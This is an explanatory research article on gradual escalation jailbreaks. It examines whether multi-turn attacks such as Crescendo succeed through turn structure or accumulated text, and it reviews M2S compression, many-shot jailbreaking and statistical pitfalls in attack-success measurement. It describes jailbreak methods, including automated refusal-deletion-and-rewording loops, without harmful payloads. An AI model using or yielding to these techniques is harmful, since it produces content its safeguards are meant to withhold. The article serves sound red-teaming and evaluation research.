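# Turn structure versus accumulated content in gradual escalation jailbreaks

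## What is a gradual escalation jailbreak, and what might make it work?

A gradual escalation jailbreak is a conversation that takes a language model in steps from harmless requests to one it would refuse if the user asked outright. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for weapon-making instructions, and a jailbreak is any input that gets a model to produce what this training should make it refuse. Many jailbreaks fit in one message, but gradual escalation takes several, and it isn't obvious why that should help when the user ends up asking for the same thing. The small steps may themselves make the model less likely to refuse. Or perhaps only the accumulated text has that effect, and the same text would have worked if the user had pasted it into a single message.

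A harmless example is a chat assistant whose operator has told it not to reveal the ending of a certain novel. (The operator's instruction stands in for a ban that would normally come from training.) A user who asks how the book ends is refused. Another user starts by asking where the novel is set, and the assistant describes a harbour town with a disused lighthouse. The user then asks about the characters, and the assistant describes two sisters, the elder of whom goes to the lighthouse at night and won't say why. When the user next asks what happens in the last chapter, the assistant reveals the ending.

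Whether gradual escalation wears a model down depends on what can change in the model between one question and the next.

### What the model reads

A turn is one user message and the model's reply, so the conversation about the novel has three turns. The transcript is everything the model reads before it answers: the operator's instructions (known as system text), the earlier messages and replies, and the new message. Chat software joins these into one long text and inserts markers that show where each message starts and who wrote it.

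The model itself does not change during a conversation. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any given text, stay as training left them. Each reply therefore depends only on the text in front of the model:

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

Here M is the model, qₜ is the user's message in turn t, rₜ is the reply, and Hₜ₋₁ is the transcript through the previous turn. The software then appends qₜ and rₜ to make Hₜ, which the model receives along with the next message. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so strictly speaking M gives a probability for each possible reply, and the same transcript can produce a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

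Suppose someone copies the conversation about the novel after its second turn, gives it to a new instance of the model, and asks about the last chapter. The new instance is as likely to give the ending as the original, even though it didn't generate the earlier replies, because the only input either one has is the same text.

This limits how boundary erosion, the claim that complying with small steps itself makes a model readier to comply with the next, could work. Agreeing to something might change a person's mood or self-image, but in a model it leaves behind only text. If erosion happens, it happens because the transcript contains earlier replies in which the model complied. This makes erosion easier to study, because an experimenter can edit, relabel or delete those replies and see what changes.

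### Counting successes

A judge decides whether each reply counts as a success. The judge can be a person, but in large experiments it is usually another model. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used two judge models for every reply, both from companies other than the one that made the tested model. The judges saw the last request and the reply to it, without the earlier turns, and chose one of four labels: complied, partial, refused or clarify. A trial counted as compliance only if both chose "complied". A human check of 100 replies matched the judges in 91.0% of the cases where the two judges agreed. A looser rule, such as one that counted partial answers as compliance, would give higher compliance rates for the same replies.

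The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of requests, that a judge counts as successful. These two measures can differ widely. Suppose an attacker tries every request in a list ten times, and each attempt has an independent one in five chance of working. The success rate is then 20% by attempts, but about 89% by requests that succeeded at least once.

### Crescendo

Both ways of counting appear in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), which introduced Crescendo, a gradual escalation attack from Microsoft. The attacker opens with a harmless question on the general topic, then keeps referring back to the model's own replies and asking for a little more each time. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan first did this by hand, with at most four attempts per task, on ten tasks and seven systems of the period, including ChatGPT with GPT-4, Gemini, Claude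 3 and LLaMA-3 70b. The attack worked in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and system.

They then automated the attack. In each round, GPT-4 reads the target's latest reply and writes the next question. The software adds the question to the target's transcript, and the target answers from that transcript. If a judge finds that the answer is a refusal, the software deletes the question from the target's transcript and tries a different wording, up to ten times in a run. The attacking model keeps a record of the deleted question. This puts the formula above into practice, because the target's transcript contains no trace of the refusal at the next attempt.

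Russinovich and colleagues ran this attack ten times on each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection of such requests. The average success rate against GPT-4 was 56.2%, and 98% of the requests succeeded at least once. The figures for Gemini-Pro were 82.6% and 100%. The rival methods did worse on both models. One of them, many-shot jailbreaking, needs only a single message, which the attacker fills with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers (about a hundred in this test) before adding the real request at the end. It averaged 37.0% on GPT-4 and 35.4% on Gemini-Pro, and succeeded at least once on 86% and 88% of the requests, respectively.

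These numbers are dated, since GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro are several generations old. They are also weak evidence about the effect of gradual steps. Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking put different text in front of the model, so the gap between their results could come from either the text or the turns. A run counted as successful if the judge accepted any reply in it, and the software could retract and reword its prompts. When Russinovich and colleagues switched the retractions off, some tasks became hard. Some successes also involved no escalation. When they looked for the fewest turns that each of 15 tasks needed, most took fewer than five, but for five of the tasks at least one model produced the forbidden text in the first turn.

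### The foot in the door

One reason Crescendo's inventors gave for expecting it to work was its similarity to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a person who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Foot In The Door*, built a jailbreak on this technique and explained it through self-perception theory, which holds that people who have agreed once keep agreeing to stay consistent with themselves. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng and colleagues, 2025) states the boundary erosion hypothesis most directly, proposing that once a model responds to a slightly harmful prompt, later and more harmful ones are more likely to succeed.

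The idea goes back to experiments that Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966. In the one Weng and colleagues describe, people who had displayed a small sign supporting safe driving were much more willing to put up a large, obtrusive one.

The foot-in-the-door effect has held up less well in people than its fame suggests. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the studies then available and found a small effect even under optimal conditions, a correlation of 0.17, or about 3% of the variation in whether people comply. The effect also needed a prosocial topic, such as road safety or charity, which requests for forbidden material don't have. Dillard and colleagues judged self-perception theory a seriously flawed explanation of the effect. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* repeated the original experiment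 in two countries. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either. It also reports that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's.

In people, the foot-in-the-door effect has reversed when the same person makes the larger request straight away, as happens in a jailbreak conversation. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) varied who made the larger request and when. People who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to the larger one than a control group that never heard the small request, provided a different person asked or two days had passed. When the same person asked straight away, they were less likely to agree than the control group. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that the technique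 sets off several processes at once, including self-perception, commitment, conformity and reactance (the urge to resist pressure), so saying that something "works like the foot in the door" does not identify its mechanism, even in humans.

Language models could show a strong effect where people show a weak one. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested classic principles of persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash in 126,000 conversations. According to Jordan's summary, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% on average, and the strongest principle was commitment, which here means starting with a small request, as in the foot-in-the-door technique. The commitment result could reflect erosion, but a small request and its answer also add relevant text to the transcript, so we can't tell from the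 higher compliance rate whether the agreeing or the added text was responsible.

Jordan's own experiment suggests the opposite. It used 60 questions that each asked for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions, which models often decline to give. Jordan put each question to nine current models, both on its own and after a neutral factual question on the same topic, which the models were expected to answer. Compliance fell on all nine models when the factual question came first, by between 3.7 and 34.5 percentage points, whereas it should have risen if any earlier "yes" made a model more likely to comply. It fell from 46.0% to 11.5% on GPT-5 mini, in the same dated version that Meincke and colleagues had used.

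This does not rule out erosion, because the warm-up was a single neutral factual question, not a series of milder versions of the forbidden request that escalated toward it.

It does count against the crude version, in which any agreement makes the next one easier. In another arm of the experiment, the models first refused an exaggerated version of the question and then got the ordinary one. Claude Opus 5's compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. So an earlier turn can greatly raise or lower compliance, depending on the model.

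### Three explanations

If the analogy with people can't explain gradual escalation, something about the transcript must explain it. There are three main candidates, and the novel shows where they differ.

According to the content explanation, only the total text matters, not how it is divided into messages. By the time the user asks about the last chapter, the transcript contains a good deal about the harbour town, the sisters and the lighthouse, and the natural continuation is to describe how the story ends. If so, the user could paste the whole conversation, including the model's answers, into one message, add the question about the last chapter, and get the ending just as often.

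The structure explanation is that the message boundaries, the author labels or the order matter. The model may continue in the vein of two helpful answers because the labels identify them as its own. A short question may look more innocent as a separate message, or the setting may have to come before the characters. Pasting everything into one message removes the boundaries and labels, so the success rate should change if either matters. The structure effect is the success rate over several turns minus the success rate of the same content in one message. It should be zero under the content explanation, but positive or negative if boundaries or labels matter. Boundary erosion in its most natural form is a structure explanation because it depends on the model itself having complied.

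According to the path explanation, the small steps matter only because they get the model to write replies it might not write in response to a bigger leap. The user in the example doesn't know about the lighthouse until the model mentions it, and the model mentions it because a question about the setting is harmless. Once the replies exist, they would work equally well if somebody supplied them in one message, so the pasted conversation should still succeed, just as on the content explanation. But the three questions in one message without the answers should do worse, because the lighthouse is missing. And in a live conversation, steps that are too big should fail, because the model refuses to write the reply that the next question builds on.

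The content and path explanations can both be true, because the content explanation covers why the model gives the last answer and the path explanation covers how the user got the material that prompted it.

Russinovich and colleagues discuss a foot-in-the-door effect, but they also proposed something close to this combination, in which the model keeps producing related text until there is "sufficient content to essentially override its safety alignment". They tested the idea on LLaMA-2 70b, a model whose word probabilities outsiders can inspect. In one test, they put more and more angry sentences before an unfinished line, and the probability of a swear word rose. The test involved no escalating series of requests, so the effect came from the text. However, it measured the choice of the next word rather than a decision to refuse.

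In another of their tests, the user asked about the history of swearing, then about the history of one swear word, then for a paragraph using "it". In place of a judge, the researchers measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure" and how likely it was to begin with "I", as in "I cannot". With the full conversation, the last request succeeded 99.9% of the time. When the last request used the word itself instead of "it", the success rate dropped below 1%.

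Boundary erosion doesn't easily explain that drop. The model had complied twice and the transcript up to that point was the same, but neither made a difference once the request contained the forbidden word. The drop is also hard to explain with any version of the content explanation based only on the amount of text. The example comes from one conversation with one old model, so it is weak evidence either way.

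The researchers also cut down the model's last reply before the final request and restored it one sentence at a time. The chance of success generally rose as sentences were restored, and it still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence. This fits both the content and the path explanations, since it suggests that the reply's text matters but that no single sentence is essential. A result from their larger experiments also fits both. When they reused questions that had worked on one model against another, most tasks still succeeded, though less often than with questions tailored to the new target, and a few almost never did. Some of the reused questions referred to text that only the original model had written.

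Their best-known comparison is harder to interpret. When they left out the opening question about the history of swearing, success on the final request fell from 99.9% to 17.3%. But this removed a small step, a message boundary and the whole text of a reply at once, so all three explanations predict a fall.

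## How can an experiment separate turn structure from content?

To find out whether the turns or the text make gradual escalation work, an experimenter has to change one and keep the other fixed. Comparing two complete attacks doesn't do that. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one multi-turn attack can beat another because it writes better prompts, makes better decisions about what to do next, or has a larger search budget. Length is another confound. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 multi-turn methods and noted that the more carefully arranged conversations also tend to be longer, so it remains unclear whether the arrangement or the length helps.

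A better approach is to save one conversation just before the model's last reply and make altered copies of it. Because the transcript is the model's only input, the experimenter can generate the last reply as many times as needed from the original and from each altered copy. Any difference in the replies beyond chance must then come from the alteration.

### Eight versions of one conversation

In the real conversation, the user asks about the novel's setting, characters and last chapter in separate messages. The compressed version puts all three questions into one message and leaves out the harbour town, the sisters and the lighthouse, because those came from the model. The flattened transcript restores these details by putting the first two questions, the model's answers to them and the question about the last chapter into one user message.

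A simulated dialogue is written in advance but uses the usual markers for messages and replies, so it looks like a real conversation. For shuffled turns, the experimenter puts the question about the characters before the one about the setting. For merged turns, the user asks about the setting and the characters in one message, gets one reply, and then asks about the last chapter. The last message alone is the question about the last chapter with nothing before it. The direct request asks bluntly how the book ends, which the assistant refused to answer at the start.

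| Condition | What it keeps | What it changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversation | Everything | Nothing | Baseline for the others |
| Compressed version | The user's messages and their order | Removes replies, message boundaries and author labels | All three explanations at once, so a drop doesn't tell them apart |
| Flattened transcript | All the text and its order | Removes boundaries and author labels | Structure, against content and path |
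| Simulated dialogue | Boundaries, labels and order | Supplies prepared replies | Path: whether someone has to lead the model to the replies |
| Shuffled turns | Text, boundaries and labels | Order | Structure, as far as order goes |
| Merged turns | The questions and their order | Fewer boundaries, larger steps | Structure (number of turns) and path (step size) |
| Last message alone | The wording of the final request | Removes everything before it | Whether the earlier turns help at all, under any explanation |
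| Direct request | The goal | Removes the earlier turns and any indirect wording | Whether the model refuses in the first place |

A simulated dialogue is informative only if its replies differ from those in the real conversation, because copying the model's replies word for word would recreate the same transcript. The experimenter can instead supply a reply about the lighthouse that nobody led the model to write. If the path explanation is right, this should work as well as the real conversation. It should also work if boundary erosion is right, since the labels attribute the reply to the model. If the simulated dialogue succeeds, a follow-up test with the same text in one user message is therefore needed to tell the two explanations apart.

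Shuffling works best on saved turns, because changing the order of questions in a live conversation also changes the replies. Merging turns live has the same drawback. If the model has to cover the setting and the characters at once, it may never mention the lighthouse. Live merging is therefore a poor test of message boundaries, but a reasonable test of the path explanation, which predicts that larger steps will yield less useful replies.

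Li and colleagues framed their experiments as a test between two hypotheses. The accumulation hypothesis is that a longer history weakens safety behaviour however the user arranges it, and the organization hypothesis is that the arrangement matters even at equal length. The content explanation differs from the accumulation hypothesis because it concerns what the text says, not just how much of it there is. Their control conditions include repeating a refused request with small rewordings, reusing mild questions, and asking questions of mixed severity in random order. These controls help test whether order matters, but they all spread the material over several turns, so none can show whether the same text would have worked as one message. Conversations of equal length can also differ in content, since repeating a refused request, for example, fills the transcript with refusals.

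An experiment can also test conditions between the full conversation and the last message alone. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) took successful Crescendo conversations and gave the model only the last turn, then the last two, and so on. In another condition, they kept the user's messages but stopped the model from drawing on its own earlier replies. They held the final answer fixed instead of generating new ones, and measured whether the model's internal activity while processing it looked more like its activity on harmful or on harmless material. Because the answer was fixed, its wording can't explain differences between conditions, but this method doesn't measure whether the model would have given that answer.

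### The structure effect

Comparing a conversation with its flattened transcript gives a content-matched comparison, in which both versions contain the same text and only the turn structure differs. For n conversations, the structure effect is

Δ = (1/n) · Σ [pᵢ(turns) − pᵢ(one message)]

where pᵢ(turns) is the probability that conversation i succeeds when the text comes in turns, and pᵢ(one message) is the probability when the same text comes in a single message. Suppose the assistant reveals the ending in 60 of 100 replies to the conversation and in 45 of 100 replies to the flattened transcript. The estimated structure effect is 15 percentage points, whereas the content and path explanations both predict zero.

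The compressed version can't give this number, because the gap between it and the conversation has two parts:

turns − compressed = (turns − flattened) + (flattened − compressed)

The first bracket is the structure effect, and the second is mainly the effect of the text of the model's replies. If the compressed version gets the ending in 20 of 100 replies, 15 points of the 40-point gap come from structure and 25 from the missing replies. The brackets can also have opposite signs, because the model's earlier replies may contain warnings that make it more likely to refuse at the end. Deleting those replies then helps the attacker. So if the compressed version works as well as the conversation, structure may still have an effect, but an attacker doesn't need the turns.

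Flattening a transcript removes both the turn boundaries and the author labels. To separate their effects, the experimenter can make two flattened transcripts, one with the words "user" and "assistant" as ordinary text before each passage and one without them. In the first, the model can still read who supposedly wrote each passage, even though the official markers are gone. Order needs a separate test because flattening preserves it.

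### What else changes in one message

Experiments on harmless tasks show how much a single-message version of a conversation can leave out. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) cut instructions such as arithmetic problems and requests for computer code into small pieces. They gave models the original instruction, the pieces over several turns, or all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message. They included the list to check whether the cutting had lost information, since that would lower performance on the list too. Across 15 models and six tasks, models averaged 95.1% of their original performance when given the list, while their performance in the conversation fell by 39%.

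So the rewording was not the main problem. But the list also lacked the models' earlier replies, and these mattered. In an extra test on four of the tasks, the user ended the conversation with a message that restated every piece. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 out of 100, against 59.1 for the conversation without the restatement and 90.9 for the list alone. Although the final message contained every piece, the earlier turns still lowered GPT-4o's score. Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the damage to models that answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers.

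In a jailbreak experiment, the replies could have the opposite effect by supplying the lighthouse. Either way, deleting them changes the content.

Formatting is another confound. The compressed version needs some format to join the questions, and *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds of list and a layout resembling computer code. A model might respond differently to a request inside a list or a piece of code even if the message contained only that request. The natural control is to put the direct request into the same format and see whether its success rate changes.

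The compressed version can also change what the judge scores. In the real conversation, the judge sees only the reply to the last question, but a model that receives three questions at once may answer all three in one reply. The last answer may then be shorter and vaguer, or the judge may count something objectionable from an earlier part of the reply, which it would not have seen in the real conversation.

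The path explanation predicts that the compressed version will do worse, but only if the model doesn't rebuild the path inside its own reply. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on what it has already written. If it answers the three questions in order, it describes the harbour town and the lighthouse before it gets to the last chapter, so the material that seemed to be missing is in the text by then. One way to test whether this affects the result is to tell the model to answer only the final question.

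Testing only conversations that have already succeeded can make the multi-turn format look more effective than it is. Many datasets consist of conversations that red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) kept because they had worked, and Ha and colleagues used such a collection. Suppose half of all attempted conversations work 90% of the time and half work 10% of the time, whether sent in turns or as one message. An experimenter runs each once in turns and keeps the successes. Nine in ten of the conversations kept are the reliable kind, so on a new run they succeed 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of the time in either format. If the experimenter reruns them as single messages and compares this 82% with the original runs, whose success rate is 100% because the failures were discarded, the turns appear to add 18 percentage points even though the format has no effect.

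Rerunning both formats removes that error, but the comparison is still biased because the attackers refined their wording for a conversation and nobody refined it for a single message.

Some attacks fail because the model doesn't understand the request, which has nothing to do with safety. This can happen in the compressed version because later questions in a conversation often contain words such as "it" or "that", which refer to replies the compressed version leaves out. The success rate is roughly the chance that the model understands the request times the chance that it complies once it has understood. If it understands 90% of requests in one format and 60% in the other, and complies with 40% of those it understands in both, the success rates are 36% and 24%. The 12-point gap is due entirely to comprehension, though it could be mistaken for a difference in safety.

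This is why Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, labelled separately whether the model had understood each request. Dropping the misunderstood trials isn't quite enough, because the remaining requests may then differ between formats. It is safer to keep only the requests that the model understood in both formats, or to run harmless requests through the same formats and measure how often the model misunderstands them.

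Judges can also create a gap. If s is the true success rate, a judge that catches a share h of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of the failures will report, on average,

measured rate = h · s + f · (1 − s)

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50% but are measured at 60% and 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but it produces more false positives on one and misses more successes on the other. They warn that the same can happen when one judge is used to compare two jailbreak methods. A judge's error rates could easily differ between a long reply that covers three questions and a short reply to one, so an experimenter should check them separately for each format.

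### Two statistical traps

Even with perfect judges and well-matched text, chance alone can look like a structure effect. One way this happens is when one side of the comparison gets more tries. An attempt with success probability p fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a set of conversations succeeds 70% of the time when sent in turns and 70% of the time in each of three single-message formats. The experimenter runs each conversation once in turns and once in each single-message format, then takes the best of the three single-message results, which is one of the scores that Ha and colleagues report. The single messages then score 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%, compared with 70% for the conversations, an apparent advantage of 27 points even though every format is equally effective. Running each conversation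 three times in turns and taking the best result would remove this advantage, as would reporting the single-message formats separately.

Published comparisons have been far more lopsided than three to one. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one method got 392 attempts at each request and the other got one. With 392 attempts, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

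Chance can also make a model seem to treat the two formats differently. If each prompt is run only once, a request may succeed in turns but fail in one message, or the reverse, even if it is equally likely to succeed in both. Gibbs and colleagues measure the share of successful attacks that succeeded in only one format, and they acknowledge that they ran each prompt only once.

Consider what this measure gives when the format has no effect at all. Each request succeeds with probability p in either format, and each format gets one run. The probability of a success in turns and a failure in one message is p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so

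P(success in exactly one format) = 2p(1 − p)

P(success in at least one format) = 1 − (1 − p)² = p(2 − p)

Dividing the first by the second gives the share of successful requests that succeed in only one format:

2(1 − p) / (2 − p)

At p = 0.25 this is 1.5/1.75, or about 86%. So even if the format makes no difference, about 86% of the successful requests would appear to depend on it. The figure is highest when jailbreaks rarely work, because two rare successes seldom fall on the same request. Disagreement between single runs is therefore evidence of a structure effect only if it exceeds what chance would produce.

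### Uneven difficulty

Both calculations assume that every request is equally hard. In practice, some requests succeed nearly every time and others never do, and this variation lowers both figures.

In the best-of-three example, the average success rate is still 70% if half the requests always work and the other half work 40% of the time. But the best of three formats is now (100% + 78.4%)/2, or 89.2%, instead of 97.3%, because extra tries don't help with requests that always work. If 70% of the requests always work and 30% never do, the best of three is 70%, the same as a single try.

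Suppose half the requests never work and the other half work half the time, so the average is still 25%. Only the second group can produce successes. Each request in that group has four equally likely outcomes across its two runs, one in each format. Three of these outcomes include a success, and in two of those three only one format succeeds. The disagreement measure is therefore 67%, down from 86%. It would be zero if a quarter of the requests always worked and the rest never did.

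This makes both figures upper limits for a given average success rate, as long as the runs are independent and the formats equally effective. An observed disagreement of 50%, for example, could come from chance alone or from chance plus a real effect. With only one run per format, we can't tell which without knowing how the difficulty is spread.

The distribution of success rates across requests can change even when the average doesn't. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled replies from two Llama 2 models at many levels of randomness. The average chance of success on a single try stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. If the researchers had looked only at the best of 49 tries, they might have concluded that randomness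 made each attempt more effective.

Repeated runs deal with this directly, because they give an estimate of p for each request in each format. They also show how much two batches of runs in the same format differ, and only a larger difference between formats can count towards a structure effect. Laban and Hayashi ran each harmless instruction ten times per format for this reason. In the multi-turn conversations, the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores on the same instruction averaged about 50 points, so a single run gives very little information about any one instruction.

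Testing the same requests in both formats, called pairing, removes another source of error. Suppose an experimenter tests 100 requests per format, drawn from the population in which half never work and half work half the time, and the format again makes no difference. With different requests in each format and one run per request, the standard error of the measured difference (the typical size of its chance error) is 6.1 percentage points. Ten runs per request reduce it only to 3.9 points, because one format may still have drawn easier requests. With the same requests in both formats, the standard error is 5.0 points for one run per request and 1.6 points for ten.

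The experimenter should also measure the effect on each request separately. If the turn structure raises the success rate by 30 points on half of the requests and lowers it by 30 points on the other half, its average effect is zero even though it matters for every request.

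## Do conversations that worked over many turns still work as one message?

Human-written jailbreak conversations worked about as often in one message as over several turns on models from 2024. The main evidence is M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn"), an experiment in which Ha and colleagues used fixed rules to compress each of 537 successful human conversations into three formats: a bulleted list, a numbered list and a layout resembling computer code. All three keep the user's messages in order and drop the model's replies. The researchers tested the original conversations and the compressed versions on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B.

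GPT-4o also judged the replies, scoring each on the StrongREJECT scale from 0 (a refusal or a harmless reply) to 1 (a reply that fully serves the harmful purpose). Ha and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.25 as a success because that threshold best matched the joint verdicts of two experts on the final replies in the multi-turn conversations. A check on another public dataset gave a threshold of 0.26. Neither check covered replies to compressed versions, so we don't know whether the judge is equally accurate on those.

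The success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | In turns | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code-like layout | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 81.4 | 68.2 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 83.2 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 95.5 |

### The 17.5-point gain

Ha and colleagues claim that single messages beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. That gap comes from GPT-4o, where the success rate was 89.0% for the best of three single messages and 71.5% for one run of the conversation. If each conversation had also been run three times, the best-of-k formula puts the success rate between 71.5% and 97.7%, depending on how unevenly difficulty is spread across conversations. The 89.0% falls within that range, so it isn't evidence that one message works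 better.

The individual formats give a fairer comparison than the best-of-three column. Their success rates are higher than the multi-turn rate in six of the twelve cases and lower in the other six, with an average change of +1.8 points. The average gain in the best-of-three column is 11.0 points, so most of that gain comes from taking the best result.

The format may still matter. With 537 conversations in each condition, chance could easily produce differences of four to six points, depending on the model. Seven of the twelve differences are larger than that, five of them increases and two decreases. The code-like layout gained 14.3 points on GPT-4o and lost 7.8 on Llama 3 70B. But the three comparisons for each model share a single multi-turn run. If the attacks happened to succeed unusually often in Llama's run, all three of its compressed versions would look less effective than they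 are.

Ha and colleagues repeated the test on two other collections of multi-turn jailbreaks, CoSafe and ATTACK_600. With a single format, the success rate rose by an average of 2.6 points on CoSafe and 5.9 on ATTACK_600. Across all three collections, it rose in 22 of the 36 comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed the same in two. Mistral 7B's rate rose in all nine. Llama 3 70B's rate fell with every compressed format on the human conversations, but on ATTACK_600 it rose with two formats and stayed the same with the third.

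On ATTACK_600, a best-of-three score can also be much higher than the score for any single format. On Llama 3 70B, the three formats succeeded 71.0%, 63.8% and 71.7% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the original conversations. Taking the best of the three formats for each conversation gave 92.2%.

### What the missing replies do and don't tell us

Compressing a conversation into one message removes most of its text. The human conversations averaged 2,732 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) over multiple turns and 1,096 as one message, a reduction of 60%. The reduction was 84% on ATTACK_600, yet that collection had the largest average gain from compression. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a conversation works only because it accumulates a lot of text.

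It is weaker evidence against the content explanation in general, because all of the user's messages remain and a model that answers them in order can rebuild much of the missing material.

The results also don't show that the structure effect is zero, since losing the replies could have cancelled it out.

The format itself may also have an effect. Ha and colleagues did not test the direct request alone in the same three formats, so Mistral 7B may just be worse at refusing requests in lists and code. Another possibility is that it loses track of earlier messages in long conversations, as models did in Laban and Hayashi's harmless tasks, and does better when everything is in one message.

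### Fewer answers of maximum severity

A reply that scores 0.25 and one that scores 1 both count as successes, so the success rate can hide a loss of quality. Ha and colleagues also reported the percentage of replies that received the maximum score:

| Model | In turns | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code-like layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 36.7 | 33.0 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 16.0 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
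| Mistral 7B | 13.6 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.7 | 15.6 | 19.7 | 22.9 |

The percentage of maximum-severity answers falls in ten of the twelve comparisons, with an average drop of 4.9 points across all twelve. The contrast with success rate is clearest on GPT-4o mini, where the code-like layout succeeds almost exactly as often as the original turns but produces maximum-severity answers 22.9% of the time instead of 31.7%. Ha and colleagues write that compression makes violations more severe as well as more likely. The claim about severity holds for the best-of-three score and for the code-like layout on GPT-4o, but not for the formats in general.

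One likely reason is that a single reply has to answer every message in the series, which leaves less room for the last answer. Two sentences on the novel's ending would break the rule but leave out most of the detail.

*X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, offers some support for this. On GPT-4.1, longer replies tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.34, though some correlation would appear even if the judge ignored length, because refusals are short and score zero. Replies to the bulleted list averaged 1,360 characters, which for a five-message conversation would be fewer than 300 per answer. Replies to the code-like layout averaged 6,558 characters. If GPT-4o behaves similarly, that could be why the code-like layout was the only format to raise that model's percentage of maximum-severity answers, though some of the extra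 length may be code.

The path explanation gives another reason. When the last message asks the model to expand on something it wrote earlier, the answer can be very detailed because the earlier reply already contains the details. Without that reply, the model may still comply, but it has less to build on. If so, the small steps improve the answer without making a refusal less likely, and a threshold of 0.25 would mostly fail to detect the improvement.

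It isn't clear how general the loss of severity is. Ha and colleagues give only average scores for CoSafe and ATTACK_600. In the single formats, these changed by about −0.01 on CoSafe and +0.05 on ATTACK_600, compared with −0.01 on the human conversations.

### Where the human conversations came from

Compression may have weakened the attacks so little because many of the human conversations weren't gradual escalation. The conversations come from Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a dataset that Li, Han and colleagues (2024) compiled from experienced red-teamers' work in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. The red-teamers attacked four versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, as well as a model trained to forget dangerous biological knowledge. For the four Llama versions, each red-teamer had 30 minutes per request, and human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked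 the apparent successes. Of those successes, 91.6% took more than one turn, but some of them might also have worked in one.

The red-teamers assigned each success one main tactic from a list of seven. Only one is gradual escalation, in which turns that seem harmless separately add up to a harmful request. The others include presenting a request as fiction, hiding it among harmless text and asking for a particular output format. It isn't obvious that a fictional frame needs its own message or a reply to that message. M2S gives no separate success rate for gradual escalation, so its averages could hide a large drop for that tactic.

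Crescendo conversations differ from those in MHJ. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a detector on single user messages and found that it could often tell MHJ messages from ordinary traffic (0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but not messages from successful Crescendo conversations (0.50). So an MHJ conversation is more likely to contain a message that looks harmful by itself, and such a message loses little without the model's replies. Russinovich and colleagues' Crescendo attack depends much more on those replies, and the M2S results don't show how well it would work as one message.

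Li, Han and colleagues removed the models' replies before releasing the dataset, so Ha and colleagues presumably had each of their four models write new replies to the saved user messages. The multi-turn condition would then be a fixed script, with no attacker to adapt the messages to the new replies. For example, a red-teamer's second message might ask about the lighthouse because the original model had mentioned one, but it would make little sense if the new model had just described a mountain village. The compressed version also lacks the original reply about the lighthouse, but it contains no new reply that conflicts with the question.

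The dataset includes only conversations that originally succeeded, but when Ha and colleagues reran them, the multi-turn success rates were between 67% and 88.5%, as the table shows. The red-teamers' wording still favours turns, but the fixed script favours the single message because the red-teamers can't respond to the model's replies. Because of this selection, the dataset also can't show how many conversations that fail in turns would have worked as one message.

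### Tactics that lost force

Ha and colleagues also looked for conversations whose scores changed drastically. They labelled the conversations with 26 tactics from a different, more detailed list. They counted a fall when a conversation scored at least 0.75 over several turns but 0 as one message, and a rise when the score went from about 0 to at least 0.75.

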